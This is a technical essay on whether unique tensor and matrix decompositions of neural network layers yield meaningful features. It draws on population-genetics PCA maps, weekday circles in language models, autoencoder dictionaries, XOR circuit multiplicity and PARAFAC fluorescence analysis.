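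A uniqueness theorem that holds for almost all tensors may also fail for the particular tensor being analyzed. *An algorithm for generic and low-rank specific identifiability of complex tensors* (2014) distinguishes generic uniqueness from the question of whether a given decomposition is unique. Trained weights are not drawn at random, and training might push them into the exceptional set where uniqueness fails. For example, if two neurons ended up with exactly the same output vector, which practically never happens with random weights, their input vectors would no longer be unique. The theorem is therefore most secure for an untrained layer, where there is the least reason to expect the factors to mean anything.

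The problem also extends beyond rank-one terms. *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties* (2022) studies sums of many other kinds of part. For a wide class of them, it reduces identifiability to whether the sums cover fewer dimensions than a count of free numbers predicts. That count does not depend on the data or the training.

A defender of uniqueness can answer that a random layer's factors are real in one sense. They are its neurons, and deleting one changes the output. This is correct, and it means that the argument leaves the third sense of "interpretable" (used by the network) untouched. But we did not need a theorem to find the neurons of a layer whose weights we already had. In the other two senses the argument holds: the random weights were there before any data, so uniqueness cannot guarantee that a factor matches a variable that generated the data,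 or that a person can describe it. (Untrained networks can nevertheless do well on automated interpretability scores, which is a problem for the scores.)

### Scrambling the inputs

A trained network's factors can also lose their readable appearance without losing their uniqueness. Multiply every input x by an invertible matrix S, and compensate by changing each neuron's input vectors:

x′ = Sx, w′ = S⁻ᵀw and v′ = S⁻ᵀv.

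The two changes cancel because w′·x′ = w·x, so the layer's output stays the same. The new tensor has a unique CP decomposition exactly when the old one did, because undoing S would turn two different decompositions of the new tensor into two different decompositions of the old one.

The weights look completely different, however. Suppose one neuron in a digit classifier has weights w that, drawn as a picture, show a horizontal stroke at the top. If S shuffles the pixels, w′ shows scattered dots, and if S mixes all the pixels at random, w′ looks like noise. A decomposition can therefore be unique whether or not its factors make recognisable pictures.

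The scrambling made the weights illegible, but it did not change what the neuron detects. The neuron's activity on every digit is the same as before. If we sort the original digits by that activity, the ones with a stroke at the top will still stand out. We can still describe the neuron and predict how it will respond to new digits, which is what legibility requires.

Illegible weights are still a problem for anyone trying to understand a network from its weights alone. In the first layer of an image classifier, each coordinate is a pixel, so the weights form a picture. Inside a language model, the coordinates have no obvious meaning, so the weights are in effect already scrambled. Pearce and colleagues could read their negation circuit only after rewriting the layer in terms of sparse autoencoder features, and the uniqueness of a decomposition cannot provide that translation.

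The defence also relies on changing the weights to match the inputs. If we scramble the digits and leave the weights alone, the neuron that used to detect a stroke now responds to an arbitrary mixture of pixels. The CP decomposition depends only on the tensor, which hasn't changed, so its unique factors are the same in both cases. The network would classify the scrambled digits badly, and a defender could restrict the claim to networks that receive the kind of data they were trained on. This restriction seems fair, but then the training makes the factors meaningful. The MNIST experiments also suggest this, because whether the eigenvectors showed strokes or stray pixels depended on how Pearce and colleagues trained the network.

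The CP decomposition does have one real advantage over eigenvectors, which is that its features don't depend on the units of the inputs. In the two-neuron layer from the previous section, the leading eigenvector for y₁ gives x₂ a weight 0.62 times that of x₁. If we measure x₂ in units half the size, its numerical value doubles, and the new leading eigenvector, expressed in terms of the original inputs, gives x₂ a weight only 0.53 times that of x₁. The feature changes because whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the units. The CP factors still compute x₁ and x₁ + x₂.

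### Waves that looked like migrations

Scientists have drawn wrong conclusions from unique factors. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most, and each later direction captures the most remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions are eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, so they are unique up to sign when its eigenvalues all differ.

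In the late 1970s the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues began using PCA to summarise how human gene frequencies vary across continents. They mapped each component and interpreted the gradients and waves they saw as traces of ancient population expansions. *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) showed that the same patterns can arise without any expansion.

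They simulated a square grid of 961 populations with constant, uniform migration and applied PCA to samples from 225 of them. In all ten runs, the first component was a gradient across the grid and the second was a gradient at right angles to it. The third was typically saddle-shaped and the fourth a mound or a bowl. The angle of the first gradient varied, but it ran from north-west to south-east in four of the runs, even though the runs were independent.

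A small example shows where these shapes come from. Three villages lie along a road. The genetic correlation between neighbours is ρ and the correlation between the two end villages is ρ², for some ρ between 0 and 1. After we subtract the average over the villages, only two components remain:

- (1, 0, −1), a gradient along the road, with eigenvalue (1 − ρ)(1 + ρ);
- (1, −2, 1), a contrast between the middle and the ends, with eigenvalue (1 − ρ)(3 − ρ)/3.

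The eigenvalues always differ, so the components are unique. But the components and their order are the same for every value of ρ. They follow from how the villages are laid out and how similarity declines with distance, so they would be the same whatever history produced that decline.

Novembre and Stephens show in their supplement that whenever covariance depends only on distance, the components of a long row of evenly spaced populations are approximately sine waves, and those of a square grid are approximately the two-dimensional cosine patterns that JPEG uses to compress photographs. A significance test does not exclude these components. In one simulated row of populations, again with uniform migration, 12 of a possible 49 were statistically significant.

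"Meaningless" would be too strong a word for these components, because they match geography. Novembre and Stephens also analysed greenish warblers, whose range forms a ring around the Tibetan plateau. The birds don't interbreed where the ends of the ring meet, so their habitat is effectively a line. The first component tracked a bird's position along that line, and the second tracked its distance from the middle. The mistake in the human case was to attribute the components to a more specific cause.

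The result does not rule out real expansions either. It shows only that PCA maps are a poor way to judge whether they happened, as the blog post *Sines of expansion* (2008) argues. In a later study described in *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios*, François and colleagues simulated the spread of early farmers across Europe and found that expansions often produce gradients perpendicular to the direction of travel. A reader who knew that an expansion had occurred could therefore still get its direction wrong from the map.

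Geneticists responded by modelling what distance alone would produce. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) combined PCA with a statistical model of spatial correlation to separate the effects of distance from other patterns. This correction adds an assumption about how the data arose, which can't be derived from the uniqueness of the components. Independent component analysis has a related problem when its sources are not independent.

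### An identifiable spectrum in language models

In their August preprint *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) looked for something in a language model that the model itself determines, then tested whether it helps explain the model. Their identifiability proof covers a spectrum, which is a list of numbers, but not CP factors or directions that an analyst could readily recover.

Their method treats the layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models, as successive moments in time. At each position in a text the model keeps a list of activations, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. An analyst chooses N functions of this list, collects their values in a vector Ψ, and fits matrices A and B so that

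Ψ(next layer) ≈ AΨ(this layer) + Bu,

where u is the information that the layer's attention step brings in from other positions. This is a finite version of the Koopman operator, which represents a nonlinear process by a linear one acting on functions of its state. The spectrum consists of the eigenvalues of A. An eigenvalue larger than 1 in size belongs to a pattern, or mode, that grows from layer to layer. A mode with a smaller eigenvalue fades, and one with a complex eigenvalue rotates.

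Replacing the chosen functions Ψ with mixtures TΨ, where T is an invertible matrix, does not change the spectrum, because A becomes TAT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen prove that the estimated eigenvalues approach the true ones, up to order, with an error proportional to 1/√M for M samples, and that no estimator can improve on that rate. Their main assumption is that the chosen functions are closed under the layer, meaning that applying the layer to any mixture of them gives another mixture of them.

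The theorem also covers the modes, but it requires an impractical number of samples for them. On GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, the guarantee for the eigenvalues requires about 10⁷ samples and the guarantee for the modes about 6.4 × 10¹⁶. The modes require more because many eigenvalues are nearly equal, so a tiny error in A can rotate the corresponding modes into one another. The experiment used about 400,000 samples, fewer than either figure, though both figures are rough because the theorem contains an unknown constant.

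To measure convergence without knowing the true spectrum, Dhor and Chen split their samples into two halves, estimated a spectrum from each, and recorded the largest mismatch. The mismatch shrank as the samples grew in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base, though mostly more slowly than the theorem predicts. The predicted exponent is −0.5, so four times as much data should halve the error. The measured exponent was −0.506 for Qwen3-8B-Base, but −0.329 for Gemma-2-2B and −0.286 for GPT-2 small, where four times the data removes only about a third of the error. Even in Qwen3-8B-Base, the median mismatch shrank more slowly than the largest one, with an exponent of −0.338.

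At least one eigenvalue has a clear meaning. The residual stream vector gets longer from layer to layer. When Dhor and Chen included the logarithm of its length among their functions, the largest eigenvalue came within about 3% of the measured growth in each model (1.137 against a measured 1.111 in GPT-2 small). But here they had chosen a function that already measured the quantity of interest.

The harder test used indirect-object identification, a behaviour that researchers understand unusually well. Given the text "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small tends to continue with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this behaviour to particular groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Dhor and Chen measured how strongly the model preferred the correct name to the repeated one on 4,096 such prompts, then removed selected directions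 from the activations at layer 9.

| Directions removed | Top modes | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25% of the preference lost | 60% |
| 32 | 41% | 67% |

Random directions never removed more than 7%, so the modes capture something the model uses, but principal components capture more of it. The modes also did not line up with the known attention heads. For the heads that copy the correct name, 96 of the 128 modes together reached an alignment of 0.260, compared with 0.125 for a random subspace and a target of 0.8.

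Dhor and Chen selected the 16 modes that contributed most to the behaviour, repeated the selection with fresh samples, and compared the subspaces that the two sets spanned. The median agreement was only 0.290, where 1 means identical subspaces. An analyst could therefore recover nearly the same spectrum twice from the same model but identify two largely different sets of modes as the circuit.

Dhor and Chen conclude that "the identifiable object and the legible object are not the same object". They support this with a theorem that the modes and the principal directions can all coincide only if the modes are perpendicular, and in all three models the modes were far from perpendicular. But the theorem is not about legibility, and nobody in the study tried to describe either set of directions. Principal components are also identifiable whenever their eigenvalues differ, and people can easily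 misinterpret them, as the genetic maps show. The experiment compares two kinds of direction by their effect on the output, so it is evidence about how the network uses them. It supports the more modest conclusion that a guarantee for the eigenvalues does not carry over to the modes an analyst would pick out.

Their work on sparse autoencoders gives a second example of this gap. Autoencoders trained from different random starts learn noticeably different features, and Dhor and Chen attribute this to a training objective that does not require closure under the layer. Their theorem shows that closure is enough for an identifiable spectrum, but it does not show that features must vary without closure, so it does not establish their explanation. They tested the explanation by adding a penalty for failures of closure. They trained autoencoders with 3,072 features, 32 of them active at a time,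 on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using three random starts at each penalty strength.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between spectra from two halves of the data | 0.0170 | 0.0101 |
| Similarity of features between random starts | 0.526 | 0.428 |
| Share of variance not reconstructed | 0.222 | 0.255 |
| Share of features that ever activate | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The spectrum became 41% more reproducible, while the dictionary became less reproducible. This can happen because any invertible mixture of the features has the same spectrum, so a penalty that stabilises the spectrum does not push training towards particular features. The dictionary may also have become less reproducible partly because features stopped activating. Only 4% remained active at a penalty strength of 10.

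Two of the study's checks failed. Dhor and Chen preregistered a prediction that autoencoder features would be further from closure than the other sets of functions they tried in at least 80% of cases. It held in 49% of 75 cases, and the outcome depended on how they chose the features. The most frequently active features were about twice as far from closure as their main set of functions, while the features with the greatest variance were closer to closure than that set. They also proposed comparing spectra to decide whether two models work in the same way. This test classified every pair of models as different, including copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random initialization, although those copies were on average closer to each other than to other models.

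The spectrum also depends on the analyst's choices more than the word "intrinsic" suggests. Under the theorem, it is a property of both the model and the space of chosen functions. Real choices satisfy closure only approximately, which leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Dhor and Chen also treat the information from attention as an outside input, although the model computes it partly from the same residual stream. When they removed the part that the residual stream predicts, the spectrum moved by five to nine times the mismatch between two halves of the data. Each version gives its own identifiable spectrum, and Dhor and Chen see no decisive reason to prefer either.

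## Can a meaningful feature lack a unique decomposition?

The squared distance of a point (x₁, x₂) from the origin is x₁² + x₂². If we turn the axes through an angle θ, the point's new coordinates are

u = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ and v = −x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ,

and u² + v² equals x₁² + x₂² for every θ. For the point (3, 4), the original axes split the total of 25 into 9 + 16, axes turned by 45 degrees split it into 24.5 + 0.5, and an axis that runs through the point itself gives 25 + 0.

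Squared distance is a perfectly good feature. A network that has to decide whether a dot lies near the centre of a picture could compute it, a person could describe it and predict its value, and removing it would spoil the answer. But it is a sum of two squares in infinitely many ways, and nothing about the function favours one of them. In the two-neuron layer, requiring perpendicular directions made the squares for y₁ unique, because the eigenvalues differed. Here both eigenvalues are 1, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector. (The same symmetry hides the axes of Gaussian latent variables.)

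A slight asymmetry would make the axes unique without making them any more meaningful. The eigenvectors of 1.01x₁² + x₂² are unique and lie along the original axes. Adding 0.01x₁x₂ rotates them by 22.5 degrees, and the new eigenvectors are also provably unique. Yet the added term changes the value by at most 0.5% of x₁² + x₂², and noise in training could easily cause a change of that size.

We therefore need to specify which object is identifiable. The function determines the whole quadratic form x₁² + x₂², including its weights. That form determines the plane of inputs that affect it, but no particular directions within the plane. The form 2x₁² + x₂² depends on the same plane but also determines two perpendicular directions within it. Finding that two directions are arbitrary is therefore not evidence that the plane or the form is arbitrary.

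### Unique planes without unique axes

Several outputs together can determine a plane even when they leave its axes free. Take a layer with four inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = (x₁² + x₂²) + (x₃² + x₄²)
y₂ = 3(x₁² + x₂²) + (x₃² + x₄²)

A CP decomposition of this layer's tensor needs four terms and is not unique, because we can rotate the axes within either bracket. A block-term decomposition, which Lieven De Lathauwer introduced in 2008, can instead split the tensor into two parts whose matrices have rank two. The matrices B₁ and B₂ for the two outputs are different mixtures of these parts, so each part must be a mixture sB₁ + tB₂. This matrix is diagonal, with entries s + 3t, s + 3t, s + t and s + t. It has rank four unless s = −t, which gives the first bracket, or s = −3t, which gives the second. The two brackets are therefore the only possible parts, up to order and scale.

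The eigenvector argument for CP decompositions explains why this works in larger cases. Two terms whose weights change by the same ratio from slice to slice share an eigenvalue, and their eigenvectors span a plane. The tensor determines the plane but not a particular basis for it. The argument holds when all the input vectors are linearly independent and no two blocks have proportional output vectors. With 512 inputs, it covers up to 256 planes. Each plane's basis can still be changed by any invertible 2 × 2 matrix, which leaves 1,024 free numbers for 256 planes, compared with the 262,144 entries of an arbitrary M.

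The analyst still chooses the number and size of the blocks. The example has infinitely many decompositions into four parts of rank one, and none into one part of rank one and another of rank three. Uniqueness is also no better evidence of meaning for a plane than for a vector, since blocks filled with random numbers would generally be unique too. But the block-term decomposition can return the squared distance as one part, whereas a CP decomposition has to split it up.

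### Circles for weekdays and months

Some language model features seem to need two dimensions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) calls a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and a separate direction for each breed of dog an example of the second. A circle is irreducible. Whichever way the axes point, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are not independent.

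To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder entries that point in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and others did the same for months and for years of the twentieth century. An automatic score for irreducibility ranked these three groups 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000. The researchers also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

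Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got almost everything wrong despite having the circles. The researchers moved the activation at the starting day's word to the point on the circle for a different day, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about that different day. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer changed with the point's angle.

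The autoencoder's plane transferred between layers better than a circle fitted to the weekday questions. Engels and colleagues measured each intervention's effect as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. In layer 8 of Mistral, the fitted circle gave −2.58 and the autoencoder's plane gave −2.01. When the researchers reused both in layer 6 without refitting, the circle gave 0.03 and the plane gave −2.32. These interventions don't depend on the choice of axes within the plane, so they are evidence that the models use the plane as a feature, even though no single direction in it represents the day of the week.

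Engels and colleagues also describe the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, and this now looks too strong. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B does ordinary base-10 addition rather than, for example, adding three days by rotating three sevenths of the way around the weekday circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into questions about months, the model answered "February". Copying in the other direction, from month questions into sums, produced the predicted total, or that total plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The model had combined the two inputs by layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

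This is compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, because moving a point on the circle for the starting month would also change the number that goes into the sum. The circle holds an input to the addition, which happens elsewhere. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to separate planes, given by sine and cosine pairs with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and to 28 neurons that compute the sums for the different periods.

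It is also doubtful that the whole circle is meaningful, rather than only the seven points for the days. Engels and colleagues found that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggests that positions between days might represent times of day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. In sentences that ended just before an hour, moving the weekday's representation halfway to a neighbouring day's changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane, which they derived from late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

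Gupta and colleagues also moved an early layer's activation steadily around the circle and found that the later layers changed little near each day and rapidly in between. When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, its activation usually stayed near one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle. They conclude that the model has seven separate states, but caution that the link between low sensitivity and genuine states is not fully understood.

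Unlike squared distance, the seven states single out seven directions in the plane. The feature could be described as seven directions or as one plane. The seven directions identify each day, but the calendar order is visible only in how they are arranged. Gupta and colleagues note that correlations in the data can produce circular arrangements, so even that order may be a by-product of the training text.

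### Different dictionaries, similar subspaces

An ordinary sparse autoencoder needs several one-directional entries to cover a circle, and an analyst must then group them. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2026) built an autoencoder whose entries are quadratic forms, so one entry can cover a whole plane. It starts from a table of the products xⱼxₖ of every pair of activations. Each entry has a symmetric matrix Wᵢ, and its activity is xᵀWᵢx, a weighted sum of those products. The autoencoder reconstructs the table by adding up the matrices, each multiplied by its entry's activity. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and entries whose activity stands out on only a few inputs.

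In this scheme, a circle needs a rank-two entry and a sphere needs a rank-three entry. In an earlier paper, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) point out that any mixture of entries is another quadratic form, so an analyst can rotate or combine entries and still work out their geometry from the weights. Like the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer, the entries respond the same way to a pattern and its opposite.

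Dooms and colleagues compared three assumptions about the entries:

- each entry is a single squared direction ("atomic");
- each entry combines a few squared directions from a shared list ("composite");
- each entry may be any quadratic form that the shared list allows ("quadratic").

On Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, the quadratic version reconstructed the products best and the atomic version worst. In layer 18, five dimensions captured most composite entries well, but the unrestricted quadratic entries used many more dimensions. Low-dimensional features appeared only when the autoencoder's design required them, which is a reason for caution about the composite entries' simple shapes.

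They then measured how well different autoencoders agreed. When only the strength of the sparsity penalty differed, individual dictionary entries agreed by 15% to 50%, even after they paired each entry with its best available match. The subspaces that the whole dictionaries spanned agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. When the autoencoders had different structural assumptions, individual entries agreed even less, but overall similarity remained high.

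For example, quadratic forms in two variables are mixtures of x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂, so they make up a three-dimensional space. The squares along any three different directions span this space. A dictionary that uses directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees therefore has the same span as one that uses 30, 90 and 150 degrees, even though they have no entries in common.

The agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a dictionary of 8,192 entries spans at most 1.6% of the roughly 525,000 dimensions filled by the distinct pairwise products of 1,024 activations. But all of the autoencoders were trained to reconstruct the same activations, so they would tend to find the directions of greatest variation whether or not those directions matter to the model. A stable subspace of 8,192 dimensions is also far too large for anyone to interpret as one feature. Someone still has to divide it into smaller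 parts, and the dictionaries divide it in different ways.

Dooms and colleagues suggest that when different dictionaries recover the same structure, researchers should worry less about which one is true and ask which one people can interpret. Some entries in their viewer are legible, such as one that places "drug" between common addictions like coffee, smoking and alcohol. They left causal tests to future work, so there is much less evidence that Qwen uses these forms than there is for the weekday plane.

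### Features at several levels of detail

Dictionaries can also differ in how finely they describe the same thing. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A six-entry dictionary can have one entry for each colour and one for each shape, and needs two active entries for a blue square. A nine-entry dictionary can have one for every combination, and needs only one. Both rebuild the activations exactly. Training an autoencoder penalises active entries, so a large enough dictionary will tend towards the combinations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, where they ask whether autoencoders find a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

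Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 autoencoders whose dictionaries had between 768 and 98,304 entries. They added entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some additions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made it worse because they duplicated what was already there, so the researchers had to remove the similar entries from the smaller dictionary when adding them. Some of these swaps replaced one general entry with several specific ones. Earlier researchers had seen this "feature splitting" when an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Other entries in the larger dictionaries resembled several entries in the smaller one, as an entry for blue squares would resemble both "blue" and "square".

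Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary. It broke an entry for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts resembled entries in smaller dictionaries. So the entries in a large dictionary are often not the smallest meaningful units. A small dictionary, however, leaves some features out. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a single correct set of units exists, and they recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

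The Einstein entry is still meaningful even though it has parts. A person can say what it responds to, and someone studying how a model recalls facts about Einstein may well want it whole. But dictionaries can also differ because one is incomplete rather than coarser, as when a smaller dictionary has no entry for a chemical element that a larger one covers.

An intervention could help choose between levels. If later layers respond to blue in the same way whatever the shape, predicting the effect of removing "blue" takes one change in the six-entry dictionary and three coordinated changes in the nine-entry dictionary. If a later layer reacts only to blue squares, the combined entry is the more convenient unit. A network could contain both kinds of layer, and then neither dictionary would be right for all of it.

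### Many explanations of one small network

In all of these cases, the rival descriptions overlap heavily. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for explanations that conflict. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network is small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output.

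Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate whose inputs are the gates before it. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. The researchers knew every weight in the network, so more precise knowledge of its parts could not have reduced this number.

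They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR has several formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They tested each match between algorithm and network by intervention, changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the matching change in the network, and checking that the two outputs still agreed. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 matches that passed perfectly, not counting any contained in a broader match. Both algorithms passed, so a perfect score on the intervention test did not settle which one the network runs.

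These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm and only place it in different neurons, and networks often have spare neurons that can do the same job. But networks still had multiple explanations under other conditions. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, possibly because less of the network was spare. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

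One of the two replies Méloux and colleagues consider is to tighten the criteria for accepting an explanation. Choosing the smallest circuit, the obvious way to do this, still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one. They find it more promising to require that an explanation cover all of the network's internal states, with causal tests to justify any omissions. This would rule out a circuit that computes XOR on its own but ignores other neurons that contribute to the answer in the full network. They also suggest testing each explanation against several criteria at once. It is unknown whether any of these changes would leave exactly one explanation, and they acknowledge that this may be impossible.

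The other reply is to accept several explanations when the aim is to predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison fits the rotated squares well, because both pairs of axes give the same squared distance for every input. No experiment on the distance could give a reason to prefer one pair, so we can use whichever is convenient without losing anything.

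It suits the XOR circuits less well, because they are only known to agree on the inputs that Méloux and colleagues tested, and only when each circuit runs alone. Any of the 85 circuits gives the network's answers on those inputs. But a circuit that includes a particular neuron and one that leaves it out suggest different results from deleting that neuron. Running the full network without the neuron would show which circuit predicted the result better.

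## When have unique tensor factors matched real causes?

Chemists use the CP decomposition to identify the fluorescent substances in a sample, and they can check its factors against solutions of the pure substances. Agreement between the two is the best evidence that unique factors can match real causes. The method began in psychology, where researchers wanted to know whether the factors they extracted from test scores corresponded to anything in people's minds.

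### Cattell's rule for finding real influences

Factor analysis explains a table of people's scores on many tests by a few hidden factors. As in any other matrix factorisation, these factors can be rotated without changing the fit. Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the PARAFAC Procedure*, gives the debate about intelligence as an example. One general ability plus several unrelated special skills can explain the correlations between tests as well as a set of correlated basic abilities can. But the two accounts predict different patterns of damage from drugs or brain injury.

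The psychologist L. L. Thurstone thought it was a mistake to look for a single correct answer. He argued that a circle on a graph can be described by its centre and radius or by other parameters, depending on the problem. Harshman accepts this when the aim is only to describe the data. But an explanation also implies results for experiments nobody has done yet, so two explanations of the same data can't both be right if they imply different results.

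Cattell (1944), in *“Parallel Proportional Profiles” and other Principles for Determining the Choice of Factors*, reviewed seven rules for choosing a rotation and argued that parallel proportional profiles was the most fundamental. To apply it, a researcher gives the same tests under two sets of conditions in which the underlying influences differ in strength. Strengthening a real influence should raise all its loadings (its weights on the tests) in the same proportion, as viewer 1's ratings all doubled at the weekend. An arbitrary mixture of influences would not behave this way. Repeating a study under the same conditions does not help to choose a rotation, because every rotation that fits the first table will also fit the second, apart from sampling error.

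Harshman extended the rule to any number of occasions and built it into the model by multiplying each factor's contribution to a person's score by the factor's strength on that occasion. The result is the CP decomposition, which Harshman called PARAFAC, for parallel factor analysis. Cattell's procedure worked only for factors at right angles, but PARAFAC does not require this. Harshman also included a proof of uniqueness, which he credited to Robert Jennrich.

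If the real causes combine in this form, they are a CP decomposition of the data. If the data have only one CP decomposition, the analysis must return the real causes. This argument is valid, but unlike the argument from uniqueness alone, it includes a premise about how causes combine, so it is sound only if that premise is true of the data.

### One exact answer, two wrong factors

Harshman was clear that the premise often fails. He distinguished influences that act on a whole system, such as inflation, from those that exist separately in each person or object, such as hostility. PARAFAC suits inflation because a rise affects every business in proportion to that business's sensitivity. It does not suit hostility, because one person may become more hostile in the same month that another calms down.

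Applying tensor decomposition to the wrong kind of data can give an exact, unique and incorrect answer. Suppose a questionnaire has one question that measures only hostility and another that measures only anxiety, and two people answer it twice.

| | Hostility, first time | Hostility, second time | Anxiety, first time | Anxiety, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

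The scores have a CP decomposition with two terms:

- a term with weights (1, 2) on hostility and anxiety, (1, 1) on the two people and (1, 2) on the two occasions;
- a term with weights (1, 1) on hostility and anxiety, (1, 2) on the two people and (2, 1) on the two occasions.

The terms give 1·1·1 + 1·2·2 = 5 for person 2's hostility on the first occasion, for instance. Kruskal's condition holds, with 6 on both sides, so no other pair of terms fits the data. Yet both terms mix hostility with anxiety. Each term also rises or falls as a whole between the two occasions, as Cattell's rule requires. Harshman expected the rule to hold "with real latent factors and only with real latent factors", but it also holds for these mixtures.

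In a larger study, a poor fit would usually warn researchers that two terms were not enough. If a hundred people's hostility changed independently over ten occasions, the hostility scores alone would form a matrix of rank ten, which two terms could not fit. The small table gives no such warning because it has only eight scores, and two terms have eight free numbers to fit them.

Early tests on real data gave mixed results. Harshman quotes Cattell's account of an experiment on hunger and thirst in two groups of rats. One group varied more in how long it had gone without food, and the other in how long it had gone without water. Cattell doubted that proportional profiles had given a meaningful solution, whereas a rule that looks for factors affecting only a few variables each gave easily recognisable drives. The failure may be due to Cattell's procedure rather than his principle, because he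 required perpendicular factors and used correlations, whose loadings do not scale proportionally when a factor grows.

Harshman had more success with speech. He analysed the pitch and the three lowest resonant frequencies of the voice for 11 people saying 8 vowels. He found a unique solution with three factors that agreed with existing theory about vowels. Agreement with theory is weaker evidence than a separate measurement of each factor, and chemists can make such measurements.

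### Why fluorescence has the right form

A fluorescent substance absorbs light at some wavelengths and emits light at others. An instrument shines one wavelength at a time on a sample (the excitation) and records how much light comes back at each wavelength (the emission). The measurements from one sample form a table, and the tables from a set of samples stack into a tensor.

In a dilute mixture, each substance absorbs light in proportion to its concentration aᵢ in sample i and its tendency cₖ to absorb excitation wavelength k. It then emits light in a spectrum bⱼ whose shape doesn't depend on the excitation wavelength. Its contribution is therefore the product aᵢbⱼcₖ, and as long as the substances don't interfere with each other, the detector receives the sum of their contributions.

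This is the form of a CP decomposition with one term per substance. Murphy, Stedmon and colleagues (2013), in *Fluorescence spectroscopy and multi-way techniques. PARAFAC*, identify its conditions with Beer's law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration. They also require that no two substances have identical spectra or are perfectly correlated, because such substances could not be separated using the data. When data depart significantly from Beer's law, they write, the components are "neither physically nor chemically meaningful".

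Rasmus Bro's 1997 tutorial on PARAFAC used an especially clean example, described in R Documentation's *Amino acids fluorescence data*. Five laboratory-made samples contained different amounts of three amino acids (tyrosine, tryptophan and phenylalanine) in buffered water. The instrument excited each sample at 61 wavelengths from 240 to 300 nanometres and measured emission at 201 wavelengths from 250 to 450 nanometres, producing a 5 × 201 × 61 tensor. With three terms whose vectors are linearly independent, the left side of Kruskal's condition is 9 and the right side is 8, so the data determine the three pairs of excitation and emission spectra, and the analyst doesn't have to choose a rotation.

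Three terms have 795 free numbers, while the tensor has 61,305 entries. A close fit is therefore evidence that the data have this form, unlike the exact fit to eight questionnaire scores. A chemist can also test the result by measuring each amino acid alone and comparing its spectra with the recovered curves. Eigenvector's *PARAFAC (PARAllel FACtor analysis) for multi-way arrays*, a software manual, describes a similar set of 27 samples containing four substances. A model with four terms gave one factor for each substance, along with its relative concentration in every sample.

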